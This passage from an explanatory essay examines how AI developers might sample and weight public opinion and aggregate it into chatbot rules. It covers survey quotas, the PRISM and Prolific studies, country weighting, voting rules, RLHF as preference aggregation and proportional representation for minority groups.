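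A lottery without a guaranteed minimum can also leave out very small groups entirely. In 19 out of 20 draws, a simple random sample of 1,000 would include between about 11 and 29 members of the community, but more than a third of such samples would include no one from a group that made up 0.1% of the population.

None of this helps the 20 people in the original example win a vote. If they were randomly drawn from their community, their 20 identical answers make it likely that at least 83% of the community agrees. Recruiting 80 more people would confirm this, but weighting would then make the 100 answers count as 20 votes. Even when the community is divided, correcting a 22-point error in the estimate for 2% of the population changes the total by less than half a point. Better information about a small group is useful only if a person or the aggregation rule considers the group's answers separately.

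### Quotas and volunteers

Few organisers can draw names from a complete list of the population. Many instead use opt-in panels, whose members have signed up to take surveys, and fill quotas so that respondents match the census on characteristics such as age and sex. Each person's chance of being selected, $\pi_i$, is then unknown. For someone who would never join a panel it is zero, so weighting cannot recover their opinion. Pew Research Center's *Why and how we’re weighting surveys for past presidential vote* lists younger adults and people who don't use the internet among the groups less likely to answer surveys.

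Quotas and weights work well if people who take part think like non-participants of the same age, sex and other measured characteristics. If they don't, a larger sample helps little. Elliott's *Introduction to Sampling and Weighting* gives the effective size of a biased sample of $n$ people as $n/(1+n\delta^2)$, where $\delta$ is the bias divided by the standard deviation of the answers. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, a bias of one percentage point makes $\delta = 0.02$ and reduces 5,000 respondents to the equivalent of about 1,700. With a bias of five points, the effective size stays below $1/\delta^2 = 100$ however many people the organisers recruit.

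This problem especially affects small groups, because weights that make a whole sample representative don't necessarily make each group within it representative. *The issue with analyzing small groups in large-N surveys* gives an example from the CES, a very large US survey. Of the respondents who had been victims of crime, 13.5% were Black, compared with 26% of victims in FBI figures. The FBI counts only crimes that reach the police, which may explain part of the gap. Members of a traditional religious community who answer online surveys for money may be younger or less observant than the rest. If so, recruiting 100 of them would give the developer an inaccurate estimate of the community's views, even with a narrow margin of error.

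Quotas can also overlook people with unusual combinations of characteristics. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, set separate quotas for seven characteristics, including religion. A panel could therefore have the right number of women and the right number of Muslims but no Muslim women. Their selection method, LEXIMIN, comes from research on citizens' assemblies. Among lotteries that satisfy the quotas, it picks the one that makes the smallest chance of selection as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. This protects people whom the quotas would otherwise almost exclude, but it doesn't guarantee anyone a fixed minimum chance.

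### Different respondents prefer different models

Sampling matters for AI values only if people want different things from a model. The best-known early evidence that they do comes from Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023 they had 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, talk with 21 language models, often about values or controversial subjects, and rate the answers. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, a Llama model fell seven places in Asia and a Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. These regional figures are uncertain, because rankings differed a good deal even between random samples of 100 participants. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) also points out that PRISM's participants were English-speaking crowdworkers and that those from Africa came from only one country.

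Kirk and colleagues also tested what happens to people who are left out. They took the model that each of several groups rated highest on average and measured how well it suited everybody else. Models chosen by 100 US men tended to suit the US sample less well than models chosen by a representative 100 people. But 100 white participants seemed to choose better for the population overall than a representative 100 did, while non-white participants were worse off. One possible reason is that a sample drawn only from the majority identifies the majority's favourite more reliably. A developer that judged its sampling only by average satisfaction would have had a reason to exclude the minority.

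A much larger study combined a floor for each group with population weights. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK through Prolific, the research-recruitment company they work for, to compare 28 models in pairs. They divided participants into 22 overlapping groups by country, age, ethnicity and politics, and collected between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons for each group. Their score for model $i$ is, in simplified notation,

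$$\theta_i^{\text{pop}} = \theta_i + \alpha \sum_g s_g u_{i,g},$$

where $u_{i,g}$ is how far group $g$'s opinion of the model departs from the average, $s_g$ is the group's share of the population and $\alpha$ is a constant. Because the departures within each characteristic average zero across groups, $\theta_i$ alone would count every age group equally, however many people it contained. The second term restores equal weight per person.

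A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic ones. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18–34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it came second and tenth in the same age groups. This is good evidence that the mix of respondents affects which model wins, but weaker evidence about values, because most conversations were requests for information and 65% of participants' comparisons of models on trust, ethics and safety were ties.

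Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, came closer to values by asking 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. When Ali and colleagues trained models on equal amounts of feedback from different groups, those trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 points better on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 points better on toxicity than those trained on men's. But people within each group disagreed a lot. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, agreement about toxicity within groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44. A quota for conservatives,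 for example, would therefore ensure that conservatives take part, but those chosen might not represent other conservatives' views.

Sana and colleagues tested whether a more representative sample produces a model closer to what the public wants. They trained several versions of a Llama model on ratings from PRISM. The first used all 1,394 available raters, the second used a panel of 145 who matched US quotas, and the third used all the raters but weighted them by their chance of selection for such a panel. In the second and third versions, they averaged each rater's comparisons so that people who had made more of them didn't count for more, which they called "one person, one voice". Another AI model, GPT-5.2, judged the answers against the 75 principles from the public exercise by Huang and colleagues. The panel's model beat the model trained on the unweighted pool 61.8% of the time, and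 the reweighted model beat that same model 52.0% of the time.

The larger number is hard to interpret. Sana and colleagues prove that reweighting has the same training objective as the panel method averaged over all the panels the lottery might draw, so better population shares alone probably don't explain why the panel did so much better. They trained on a single panel, which may have been a lucky draw. The model also went over the panel's much smaller set of ratings many more times, although the panel still did better when they shortened its training. Only 56 of the 145 "US" panellists had come from PRISM's US study. The 52.0% is the fairer estimate of reweighting's effect, which is small.

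Even a perfectly representative sample of people can't choose an option they aren't offered. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers written to reflect different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. The English answers that 21 leading models gave to the same prompts matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model produced four answers in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets included any answer with traditional values. Asking for four answers that represent diverse values raised this to 60%. If the developer's 60 rules all take a secular view of religion, recruiting 100 members of the community will show only which of those rules they find least objectionable.

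### People or countries

Many chatbots have users worldwide, so a developer also has to decide whether to give equal weight to people or to countries. The table shows what percentage of the total weight each of the five countries in Zhang and colleagues' survey would have under three rules, using approximate recent populations. The last column shows each country's share of the preference pairs (a chosen and a rejected answer) that *PALMs* (2026) took from a dataset Zhang and colleagues collected in the same countries.

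| Country | Equal per person | Equal per country | 5% each, rest by population | Share of preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 68 | 20 | 56 | 33 |
| United States | 16 | 20 | 17 | 18 |
| Brazil | 10 | 20 | 12 | 16 |
| France | 3 | 20 | 7 | 16 |
| Italy | 3 | 20 | 7 | 17 |

*PALMs* uses the pairs to train a separate model for each country, so the relative number of pairs from each country doesn't affect the result. A developer that pooled them without weights would give an Italian about 12 times the influence of an Indian without deciding to. The four-country survey in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) had 205 respondents in China and 150 in Australia, and a simple average of all the answers would favour Australians even more.

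Equal weight per country gives each Italian about 25 times the weight of each Indian. One might defend this on the grounds that a country's culture deserves a hearing regardless of its size. Weighting people equally would let India outvote everyone else only if Indians agreed with one another, and Zhang and colleagues found people with very different values in all five countries. Countries are also a poor stand-in for persistent minorities. India has roughly 200 million Muslims, more than three times the population of Italy, but they would share India's 20% with all other Indians.

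The European Parliament allocates seats by population, with a minimum for each country. The Treaty on European Union gives each member state at least six seats and at most 96, so Malta has one member for roughly 90,000 residents and Germany has one for roughly 870,000. The 5% floor in the table works similarly and gives each Italian about three times the weight of each Indian.

Six seats are useful in a parliament because the members can speak, sit on committees and persuade colleagues. A developer could copy this in a deliberative panel, but six survey respondents could not persuade anyone, and their answers would have a margin of error of about 40 points. For a survey, it makes more sense to guarantee each country enough respondents for a reasonably precise estimate. Kalton and colleagues note that equal samples are best for regional estimates and proportional ones for national estimates,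 and the same conflict arises between countries and the world. If the developer recruited 3,000 people in each of the five countries and weighted them by population, the effective sample would fall from 15,000 to about 6,000. The margin of error would still be 1.3 points for the total and 1.8 for each country, and every person would count equally.

A minimum of 100 respondents in each of the 193 UN member states would require 19,300 people, fewer than Petrova and colleagues recruited in two countries. The difficulty would be finding respondents in every country. Kirk and colleagues could set up dedicated studies in only 33 countries besides the UK and US, because they needed English speakers who were already on Prolific.

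### Who belongs to the public

The calculations so far have taken the population as given. In the example, the community made up 2% of adults. Suppose that a quarter of its members use chatbots, compared with half of other adults. If the developer counts only users, the community's share falls to 1%. Equal weighting doesn't determine which figure is right, because someone must first decide whom to include.

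Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, calls the question of who is included "standing" and argues that designers can't answer it by consulting society's values, since those values depend on who counts as a member of society. He points out that designers could bias the result by giving standing only to their allies, which wouldn't require tampering with any votes. A developer might define its public as its paying subscribers for an innocent reason, such as having their email addresses, and still get rules that suit people who can afford a subscription.

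A chatbot also affects people who never use it. An employer may ask one to rank job applications, and a schoolchild may ask one what a small religious community believes. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for public deliberation on AI, wants community decisions about AI to include the views of everyone they affect. In *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026), Rose similarly complains that people affected by AI often have no part in shaping it. Kirk and colleagues did include some non-users in PRISM, where 16% of participants had never, as far as they knew, used a language model. But all of them had joined an online panel, so people who avoid the internet were still missing.

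Almost everyone is affected by AI in some way, and a developer can't ask them all about everything. If the people included get equal votes and everyone else gets no say, the choice of whom to include matters a great deal. One alternative is to give people say in proportion to what they have at stake. Someone who thinks people are owed only enough say, rather than equal say, could instead guarantee non-users a hearing on the rules that concern them, such as how the chatbot describes their religion, without a vote on the rest. An egalitarian could fairly object that this makes non-users second-class participants, and that developers could ignore a hearing much more easily than a vote.

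Baum also mentions animals and AI systems as possible members of society, but animals can't answer a survey. For human non-users, a developer can at least check how much including them changes the results. If it recruits enough of them and records who uses chatbots, it can calculate each result twice, once for users and once for all adults. Where the same rule wins both times, the developer can adopt it without first deciding whether to count non-users.

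## Combining answers when every person counts the same

Once the developer has chosen its public and weighted the answers so that each person counts the same, it still needs an aggregation rule to combine them. Equal weighting excludes few such rules. A rule treats people alike if swapping any two participants' answers would not change the result, a property that social choice theorists call anonymity. Majority voting, adding up everyone's ratings, taking the median rating and many other rules have this property, yet they can produce different winners from the same answers.

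### Majority, sum and Borda

Suppose 100 people rate two candidate rules for the chatbot, A and B, from 0 to 10.

| | Rating from each of 60 people | Rating from each of 40 people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 6 | 1 | 400 |
| Rule B | 5 | 9 | 660 |

A wins a majority vote by 60 to 40, but B has the higher total score. A defender of the majority vote can say that most people wanted A and nobody's opinion counted for more than anyone else's. A defender of the sum can say that if B is chosen over A, 60 people lose one point each and 40 people gain eight points each. Both methods count every person once. The median also treats everyone alike, and it favours A by 6 to 5.

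The sum only makes sense if people use the scale in roughly the same way. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, point out that doubling one person's numbers can change which option has the highest total, even though that person's order of preference stays the same. People can also exaggerate. If the 60 realised they were about to lose and rated A 10 and B 0, A would win by 640 to 360.

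An obvious precaution is to rescale the ratings so that each person's favourite gets 1 and their least favourite gets 0. Then nobody gains by using more of the scale. But with only two options, the rescaled ratings show only which one each person preferred, so adding them up amounts to a majority vote, which A wins by 60 to 40.

Rankings avoid the problem of scales. Under the Borda count, a person who ranks $m$ options gives $m-1$ points to the first, $m-2$ to the second and so on, down to 0 for the last. Suppose 51 people rank three rules A, B, C and the other 49 rank them B, C, A. A would beat either of the other rules by 51 to 49 in a head-to-head vote. Yet B wins the Borda count with 149 points, against 102 for A and 49 for C, because everyone ranks B first or second while 49 people rank A last.

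The Borda winner depends on which options are on the list. All 100 people prefer B to C, yet removing C makes A win by 51 to 49. A also wins, by 202 to 198, if the organisers keep C and add a slightly worse version of A that everyone ranks just below A. The staff member who draws up the list can therefore decide the winner without miscounting any votes. The 51 people who prefer A to B can also make A win if they all pretend to like B least, which gives A 102 points, C 100 and B 98.

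A different problem with majority voting is that sometimes no option beats all the others. If 34 people rank the rules A, B, C, another 33 rank them B, C, A and the last 33 rank them C, A, B, then about two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. Whichever rule the developer adopts, about two-thirds of the participants will prefer the same alternative.

### Harsanyi's case for adding up

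The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for a sum. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out how AI researchers use it before they criticise it. Assume that each person's preferences, including preferences between gambles, satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, so that a utility function $U_i$ can represent them. Assume that the AI system's preferences satisfy the same axioms, and that if everybody prefers one outcome to another, so does the system. If people also agree about the probabilities, the system's utility function must have the form

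$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x),$$

where the weights $w_i$ don't depend on the outcome $x$. Roughly, this is because the expected utility of a gamble is an average over its possible outcomes. Unanimity ties the system's average to the averages of the individuals, and the only way to combine averages so that the result is always an average too is to add them up with fixed weights.

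The theorem doesn't say that the weights should be equal. Giving one person all the weight would satisfy every assumption, because whatever everybody prefers, that person prefers too. Harsanyi had a separate argument for equality, which uses a veil of ignorance. Imagine someone who has to choose between rules A and B without knowing which of the 100 participants she will turn out to be. She gives herself a 1% chance of being each of them and cares only about her expected utility. If the ratings in the table are utilities, A is worth $0.6 \times 6 + 0.4 \times 1 = 4.0$ to her and B is worth $0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 9 = 6.6$. She chooses B, as anyone using the equal-weight sum would. (A more cautious chooser might care most about how badly things could turn out, which is a reason to guarantee people a minimum.)

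Equal weights have no definite meaning until someone decides how to compare utilities between people. Doubling $U_i$ and halving $w_i$ leaves the sum unchanged, so an organiser can describe the same rule as giving person $i$ a full weight or half a weight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that some comparisons are easy. For example, if refusing to wear a mask spares one person a little inconvenience but makes another severely ill, the second person's preference should count for more. But they argue that such judgments need a moral justification, which expected utility theory can't supply.

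They also object that the preferences a developer collects may not be the ones it should add up. Suppose it asks people whether they would enjoy a chatbot that could write copyrighted stories, and most say yes. An equal-weight sum of their answers may be a good guide to how much people would enjoy the chatbot but a poor guide to whether it should write the stories, because the developer never asked people to consider the copyright holders.

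Developers often ask people to judge whether a response is harmful. If most of them don't recognise an antisemitic trope, equal weighting will classify it as harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest selecting people whom the harm affects most directly, or sometimes giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. Someone who believes in an equal say can accept the first suggestion fairly easily, because judgements about harm are evidence, and some people can give better evidence than others without having a greater right to decide. Unequal weights are harder to justify this way when people are asked what they want.

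Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that nobody could build a system that optimised the preferences of all humanity, because the computation would be intractable and the companies able to build it would have no incentive to do so. This is plausible, but it is a weak objection to adding up 1,000 people's ratings of 60 rules.

Under their contractualist alternative, developers should align AI systems with standards that the people concerned have negotiated and that the developers can justify to each of them. Copyright holders, for example, might get a veto over the copying of their work even if most people would enjoy the copies. When people can't agree, they can often use separate systems, or developers can ask what they *would* have agreed to. This answers some of the complaints about majorities, but a chatbot still needs default rules. If 60 people reject rule B and 40 reject rule A, each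 group for reasons it finds decisive, giving everyone a veto blocks both, and the chatbot keeps doing whatever it did before the exercise.

### Preference training as a vote

Many developers combine preferences without holding anything they would call a vote. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, analyse as a way of aggregating preferences, annotators see a prompt with two possible responses and choose the better one. The developer pools these choices and uses them to fit a reward model, which gives each response $y$ a score $r(y)$. The usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that people choose $y$ over $y'$ with probability

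$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}.$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce responses with high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

The scores a developer fits don't show whether people disagreed with each other. If 60 people choose response A and 40 choose response B, the reward model puts A ahead by $\ln(60/40) \approx 0.41$. It would learn the same gap from 100 people who each wavered and chose A 60% of the time. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the scores as those of a "mythical" user whose preferences best explain everyone's choices.

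The last step can then magnify the majority's lead. In Halpern and colleagues' idealised version, the trained chatbot gives response $y$ with a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)e^{k r(y)}$, where $\pi_0(y)$ is its original probability and $k$ is how hard the developer optimises. If A and B were equally likely before training, the chatbot gives A 60% of the time when $k = 1$. When $k = 10$, it gives A 98% of the time, so the 40 people who preferred B get it in one answer out of 50.

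Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this kind of training ranks responses by their Borda counts. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs of responses drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each response any score. If A, B and C in the example of 51 and 49 people are responses, and the developer fits a Bradley–Terry model to everyone's choices, B's score is about 0.71 higher than A's. The model then predicts that 67% of people would choose B over A, although only 49% did, because everyone's choice of B over C raises B's score.

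A small change in how the developer prepares the data reverses the result. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers first replace the annotators' split votes on each pair with the majority's choice, treating the minority votes as noise. This changes the voting rule, because the same training then ranks responses by how many head-to-head majority votes they win (the Copeland rule). A wins two such votes and B wins one, so A comes first.

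Developers could choose the rule deliberately. *Differential Voting* (2026) presents training objectives that correspond to several classical voting rules, including Copeland and the Kemeny rule, which selects the ranking that contradicts the fewest of people's pairwise preferences. All of these rules count everyone equally, so a developer with that goal still needs another reason to choose one over the others.

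### What comparisons leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues use a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to college to show the harm in ignoring how strongly people feel. Most of its customers have high incomes and would slightly rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Trained on their feedback, the chatbot mentions the grants less, which helps most users slightly but seriously harms students who need the money. Adding up how much each user gained or lost, with every user weighted equally, would favour mentioning the grants. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so giving more weight to strong feelings is not always an improvement.

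If the developer asks each person only one question and half choose each response, no method of counting can show whether everybody is indifferent or two opposed groups both care deeply. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to distinguish such populations. The organisers would have to keep track of which answers came from the same person, but pooling normally prevents this.

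Gölz and colleagues calculate how much average satisfaction a developer can lose in this way. They assume that people's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a number $\beta$ describes how reliably people choose the response they like more. At $\beta = 5$, someone comparing the best possible response with the worst would choose correctly over 99% of the time. Even so, if each person makes one comparison, every method has a worst case in which the best achievable average utility is at least

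$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}} \approx 2.5$$

times what the method delivers. For large $\beta$, RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad as this limit. If the chatbot also has to stay close to its earlier behaviour, the loss can grow exponentially with $\beta$ or have no limit at all, depending on how the developer picks the pairs.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback comes very close to the limit. It drops the scores and looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture would beat, on average, in a vote between them. When majority preferences form a cycle, as they did with the groups of 34, 33 and 33, the chatbot would give each of the three responses about a third of the time, which a committee that has to adopt a single rule can't do.

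These are worst cases, not estimates of how much real chatbots lose. A better guarantee for the average doesn't necessarily protect a minority better. In the example with 51 and 49 people, Nash learning would produce a chatbot that always gave response A, which the 49 like least, while ordinary RLHF would favour the compromise.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, worried more generally that training methods of this kind suit some moral theories better than others. Reinforcement learning maximises a total, so developers will probably find it easier to align AI with theories that do the same, such as utilitarianism. He thought it less obvious how they could use it for a theory on which people should have *enough* of certain goods, or for rights, which he described as claims that resist aggregation. If he is right, a developer who uses a standard method for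 convenience may favour one side in the dispute between equal say and enough say without having considered it.

### Training can reverse a unanimous preference

If all 100 people prefer one response to another, any reasonable rule should rank it higher. Economists call this requirement Pareto optimality. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proved that RLHF can fail it when the reward model is linear, meaning that it scores a response by multiplying each measured feature by a weight and adding the results. Bradley–Terry training, along with a broad family of similar methods, can give the response that everyone prefers a lower score. It can also fail pairwise majority consistency, which requires the final ranking to agree with the majority on every pair whenever a linear model could produce such a ranking. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards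 in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) points out a wrong value in the proof but says that it can be corrected and the result stands.

The failure arises because the same few weights have to fit every comparison at once. The following numbers fit a minimal example in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026). Suppose everyone values accuracy ten times as much as warmth, so a response's true worth is its accuracy plus a tenth of its warmth.

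| Response | Warmth | Accuracy | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 |

Everyone ranks the friendly response first, the careful one second and the plain one last. Two of the three pairwise comparisons involve a large difference in warmth, while differences in accuracy are tiny. If the training limits the overall size of the weights, the model fits the data best by putting almost all the weight on warmth. It then ranks the plain response above the careful one, although everyone prefers the opposite order. Hollender and Kraiczy explain that disagreement between voters can limit the weights in the same way, so the problem can arise even if the developer doesn't impose a limit.

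Hollender and Kraiczy show that a more flexible reward model can still override unanimous preferences, whether it is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and suitable limits on its parameters. They get better results by placing conditions on the data. If the comparisons cover all directions evenly and the differences between responses are all the same size, a linear model respects unanimity under suitable assumptions, though it can still fail pairwise majority consistency.

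Nasipuri and colleagues instead take the data as given, let each response's score depart from the linear formula, and measure how large the departures must be to satisfy both requirements. These corrections aren't available for responses that nobody has rated, so they also designed a method whose linear part works better without corrections. On a real dataset, it broke the requirements 16% less often than ordinary linear training, so most of the violations remained.

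These results could matter for a public exercise even though 1,000 people rarely agree about anything. Hollender and Kraiczy make a similar point about disagreement, so they treat written principles as the voters. If participants adopt three principles by a fair vote and the developer trains on comparisons under each one, the chatbot could learn to favour a response that is worse on all three. The proofs show only that this is possible, not how often it happens in practice, and they use models much simpler than a modern chatbot's reward model.

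### People who compare more responses

The theorems usually assume that everyone supplies the same number of comparisons, as Gölz and colleagues do to keep their exposition simple. In practice, people often supply different numbers. Let $P_i$ be the set of comparisons that person $i$ makes, in each of which they prefer a response $x$ to a response $y$. Bradley–Terry training minimises

$$\sum_i \sum_{(x,y)\in P_i} \log\left(1+e^{r(y)-r(x)}\right).$$

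The formula contains one term for each comparison, so every comparison counts equally and a person who makes 20 has four times as much weight as a person who makes 5. OpenAI's participants could differ by this much. Suppose 60 people prefer short answers and judge 5 pairs each, while 40 prefer long answers and judge 20 pairs each. The developer has 300 choices for short answers and 800 for long ones. If the pairs are otherwise alike, its reward model will predict that people prefer long answers 73% of the time, even though 60% of them prefer short ones.

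The simplest correction, which Sana and colleagues used, is to divide each person's terms by the number of comparisons they made. This restores the 60–40 split and gives people equal weight overall, but not on each question. If one person judged 5 pairs and another judged 20, the first person's answer on a pair they both saw counts four times as much as the second's. The developer could weight them equally on that pair instead, but the second person would then have more weight overall. Asking everyone for the same number of comparisons avoids this choice, but it means turning away people who are willing to do more.

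None of these corrections helps if the raters are unrepresentative. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) raises this problem about the contractors who label training data.

### How a group loses every vote

A persistent minority can arise whenever organisers decide each question separately by majority. Suppose 100 people vote on 60 rules and every vote ends 60 to 40. The table compares the results when the same 40 people lose every vote with the results when the 40 losers are drawn at random for each vote.

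| Votes won, out of 60 | Same 40 lose | Different 40 lose |
|---|---|---|
| Average per person | 36 | 36 |
| Person with the fewest wins | 0 | About 27 |
| Person with the most wins | 60 | About 45 |

Nobody could tell the two exercises apart from the result of any one vote, or from how often people got their way on average. An egalitarian who cares only about the weight of each vote has no objection to either. Someone who thinks people are owed enough influence or satisfaction could object to the first and accept the second.

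Defenders of majority rule usually reply that majorities shift. People who lose on one issue win on another, so those in the majority have a reason to treat the losers decently, because they may lose next time. This is a good reply when different questions divide people in different ways. Members of the small religious community may well agree with most other participants about how a chatbot should handle medical advice, political arguments or requests for help with homework.

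The argument is much weaker for the exercise in which the group of 20 lost 60 times, because all the rules were about religion. The developer chose a narrow agenda, which made it likely that the same people would lose each time. Adding 200 rules about other subjects would let the group win a larger share of the votes, but it would not give the group more voting power, and wins on rules about homework may not make up for losses on rules about prayer.

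Politicians in a minority can sometimes trade votes, supporting a bill they don't much care about in return for help with one they do. People filling in a survey separately can't make such deals, and a yes-or-no vote doesn't let them say which three of the 60 rules matter most to them. Adding up ratings would let them say so, and in the first example it gave the 40 people the rule they wanted. But if 20 people all rate one rule 10 and its rival 0, they give it a lead of only 200 points. The other 980 people cancel that lead if they prefer the rival by an average of just over 0.2 points each. To protect a group this small from even a mild opposing preference, the developer would need something beyond equal weights, such as a proportional rule or a floor.

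## Combining answers with a guaranteed minimum

Proportional rules and floors can both give a small group something it would never win in a series of majority votes. Suppose 100 people choose ten principles for a chatbot from a list, and each person may approve as many as they like. Seventy approve one set, 20 approve a second and 10 approve a third. The sets don't overlap, and each contains at least ten principles.

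If the developer adopts the ten principles with the most approvals, all ten come from the largest group's set. Under proportional approval voting, each person gives a list one point for the first principle on it that they approve, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third and so on, and the list with the most points wins. A seventh principle for the 70 people adds 70/7 = 10 points, the same as a second for the 20 or a first for the 10, while an eighth for the 70 would add only 8.75. The winning list therefore has seven principles from the largest group's set, two from the middle group's and one from the smallest group's. A developer could instead guarantee each group one principle from its set, then fill the other seven places by number of approvals.

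| Rule | Principles for the 70 | For the 20 | For the 10 | Average number a person approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most approvals | 10 | 0 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Proportional | 7 | 2 | 1 | 5.4 |
| One each, then most approvals | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5.9 |

The first two rules both weight everyone equally, but they give different results for three of the ten principles. The proportional rule and the floor give different results for only one. So a participant who is told that a rule weights everyone's input equally still knows very little about how it will treat a small group.

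The floor is better than the proportional rule for the average participant but worse for the 20, who get the same minimum as a group half their size. The developer also has to decide what counts as a group. If every religion gets a guaranteed principle, people may ask why every region doesn't. The rule is no longer anonymous, because swapping a believer's answers with an outsider's could change which principle the religion gets. Proportional approval voting needs no list of groups, because people form a group by approving the same principles.

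### How big a group has to be

Researchers who study elections with several winners can define a guaranteed minimum without naming any groups. Suppose $n$ people choose a list of $k$ principles. The list satisfies justified representation if, in every group of at least $n/k$ people who all approve the same principle, at least one person approves something on the list. Here $n/k = 10$, so the list with ten principles for the 70 fails and the other two pass.

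Justified representation is so weak that a list with one principle for the 70, one for the 20 and eight for the 10 would pass too. A stronger version, extended justified representation, scales the guarantee with the size of the group. If at least $\ell n/k$ people agree on $\ell$ principles, at least one of them must approve at least $\ell$ principles on the list. In this example, only the list with seven, two and one passes the stronger version.

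Now suppose the groups have 71, 20 and 9 members. The nine have no claim under justified representation, so the developer may adopt eight principles for the largest group and two for the next. This cut-off reflects the limited number of places. If groups of nine had a claim, there could be eleven of them among 100 people, and ten places can't satisfy eleven groups that agree on nothing. Proportional approval voting still gives the nine a principle here, because their first principle is worth 9 points and an eighth for the 71 is worth only about 8.9. But it would give nothing to a group of eight alongside groups of 72 and 20.

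A group of ten can also lose its claim if one member approves even one principle from the largest group's set. Justified representation requires only that *someone* in the group approve something on the list, and the other nine are too few to have a claim of their own.

The group of 20 among 1,000 participants would have a claim only if the developer chose at least 50 rules, since $1{,}000/50 = 20$. If it chose ten, the group would need 100 members. The required size also depends on how many people take part, so if 1,000 more joined, the 20 could lose their claim even though their own situation hadn't changed. A group is therefore guaranteed an absolute minimum only if it is large enough relative to everyone else.

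### Drafting statements for every group

Justified representation normally applies to a fixed list of options. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to open questions. People answer in their own words, and a language model drafts statements to represent them. Each statement is meant to stand for an equal share of the participants.

Let $u_i(a)$ be how well statement $a$ captures person $i$'s view. The process assigns each of the $k$ statements to $n/k$ of the $n$ people, rounded up or down. The result satisfies balanced justified representation if, for every level $\theta$, whenever a group of at least $n/k$ people would all rate some statement $a$ at $\theta$ or higher, at least one of them is assigned a statement they rate at $\theta$ or higher.

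To choose five statements for 100 people, the process first looks for a statement that a group of 20 people all like. It rates each option by how much the least enthusiastic of the 20 likes it, and picks the highest-rated one. It assigns that statement to the 20, sets them aside and repeats the search among the remaining 80, continuing until it has five statements.

To see why this works, suppose that 20 people would all rate some statement at 5 or higher, but each ends up with a statement they rate below 5. Consider the round in which the process sets aside the first of them. All 20 were still available when that round began, so the process could have chosen the statement they agreed on. It would have chosen a different one only if the 20 people with the highest ratings for that statement all rated it at 5 or higher. The person it set aside must therefore have rated their statement at 5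 or higher, which contradicts the assumption.

The proof assumes that the language model always finds the best statement and predicts everyone's ratings perfectly. When Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4o, its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two ratings differed, it correctly predicted which was higher 86.7% of the time. GPT-4o seemed to be good at drafting a statement for a given set of people but poor at finding people who could agree, so the researchers used a clustering method for that step.

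They then tried the whole process on abortion policy. They collected the opinions of 100 US residents, produced five statements and asked a new sample of 100 residents to rate them. After they matched the statements to equal-sized blocs, 84 people said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one person gave a rating below "well". This is an impressive result on such a divisive subject, but it shows only how well five statements can describe a range of opinions. People might have been much less happy if they all had to live under the same five statements.

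This matters for a chatbot because its rules apply to everyone who uses it. A summary can include both "never joke about religion" and "joke about religion freely", but a chatbot can't follow both as general rules. A developer could still give the five statements to a panel that drafts the rules, so its members know which views they have to deal with.

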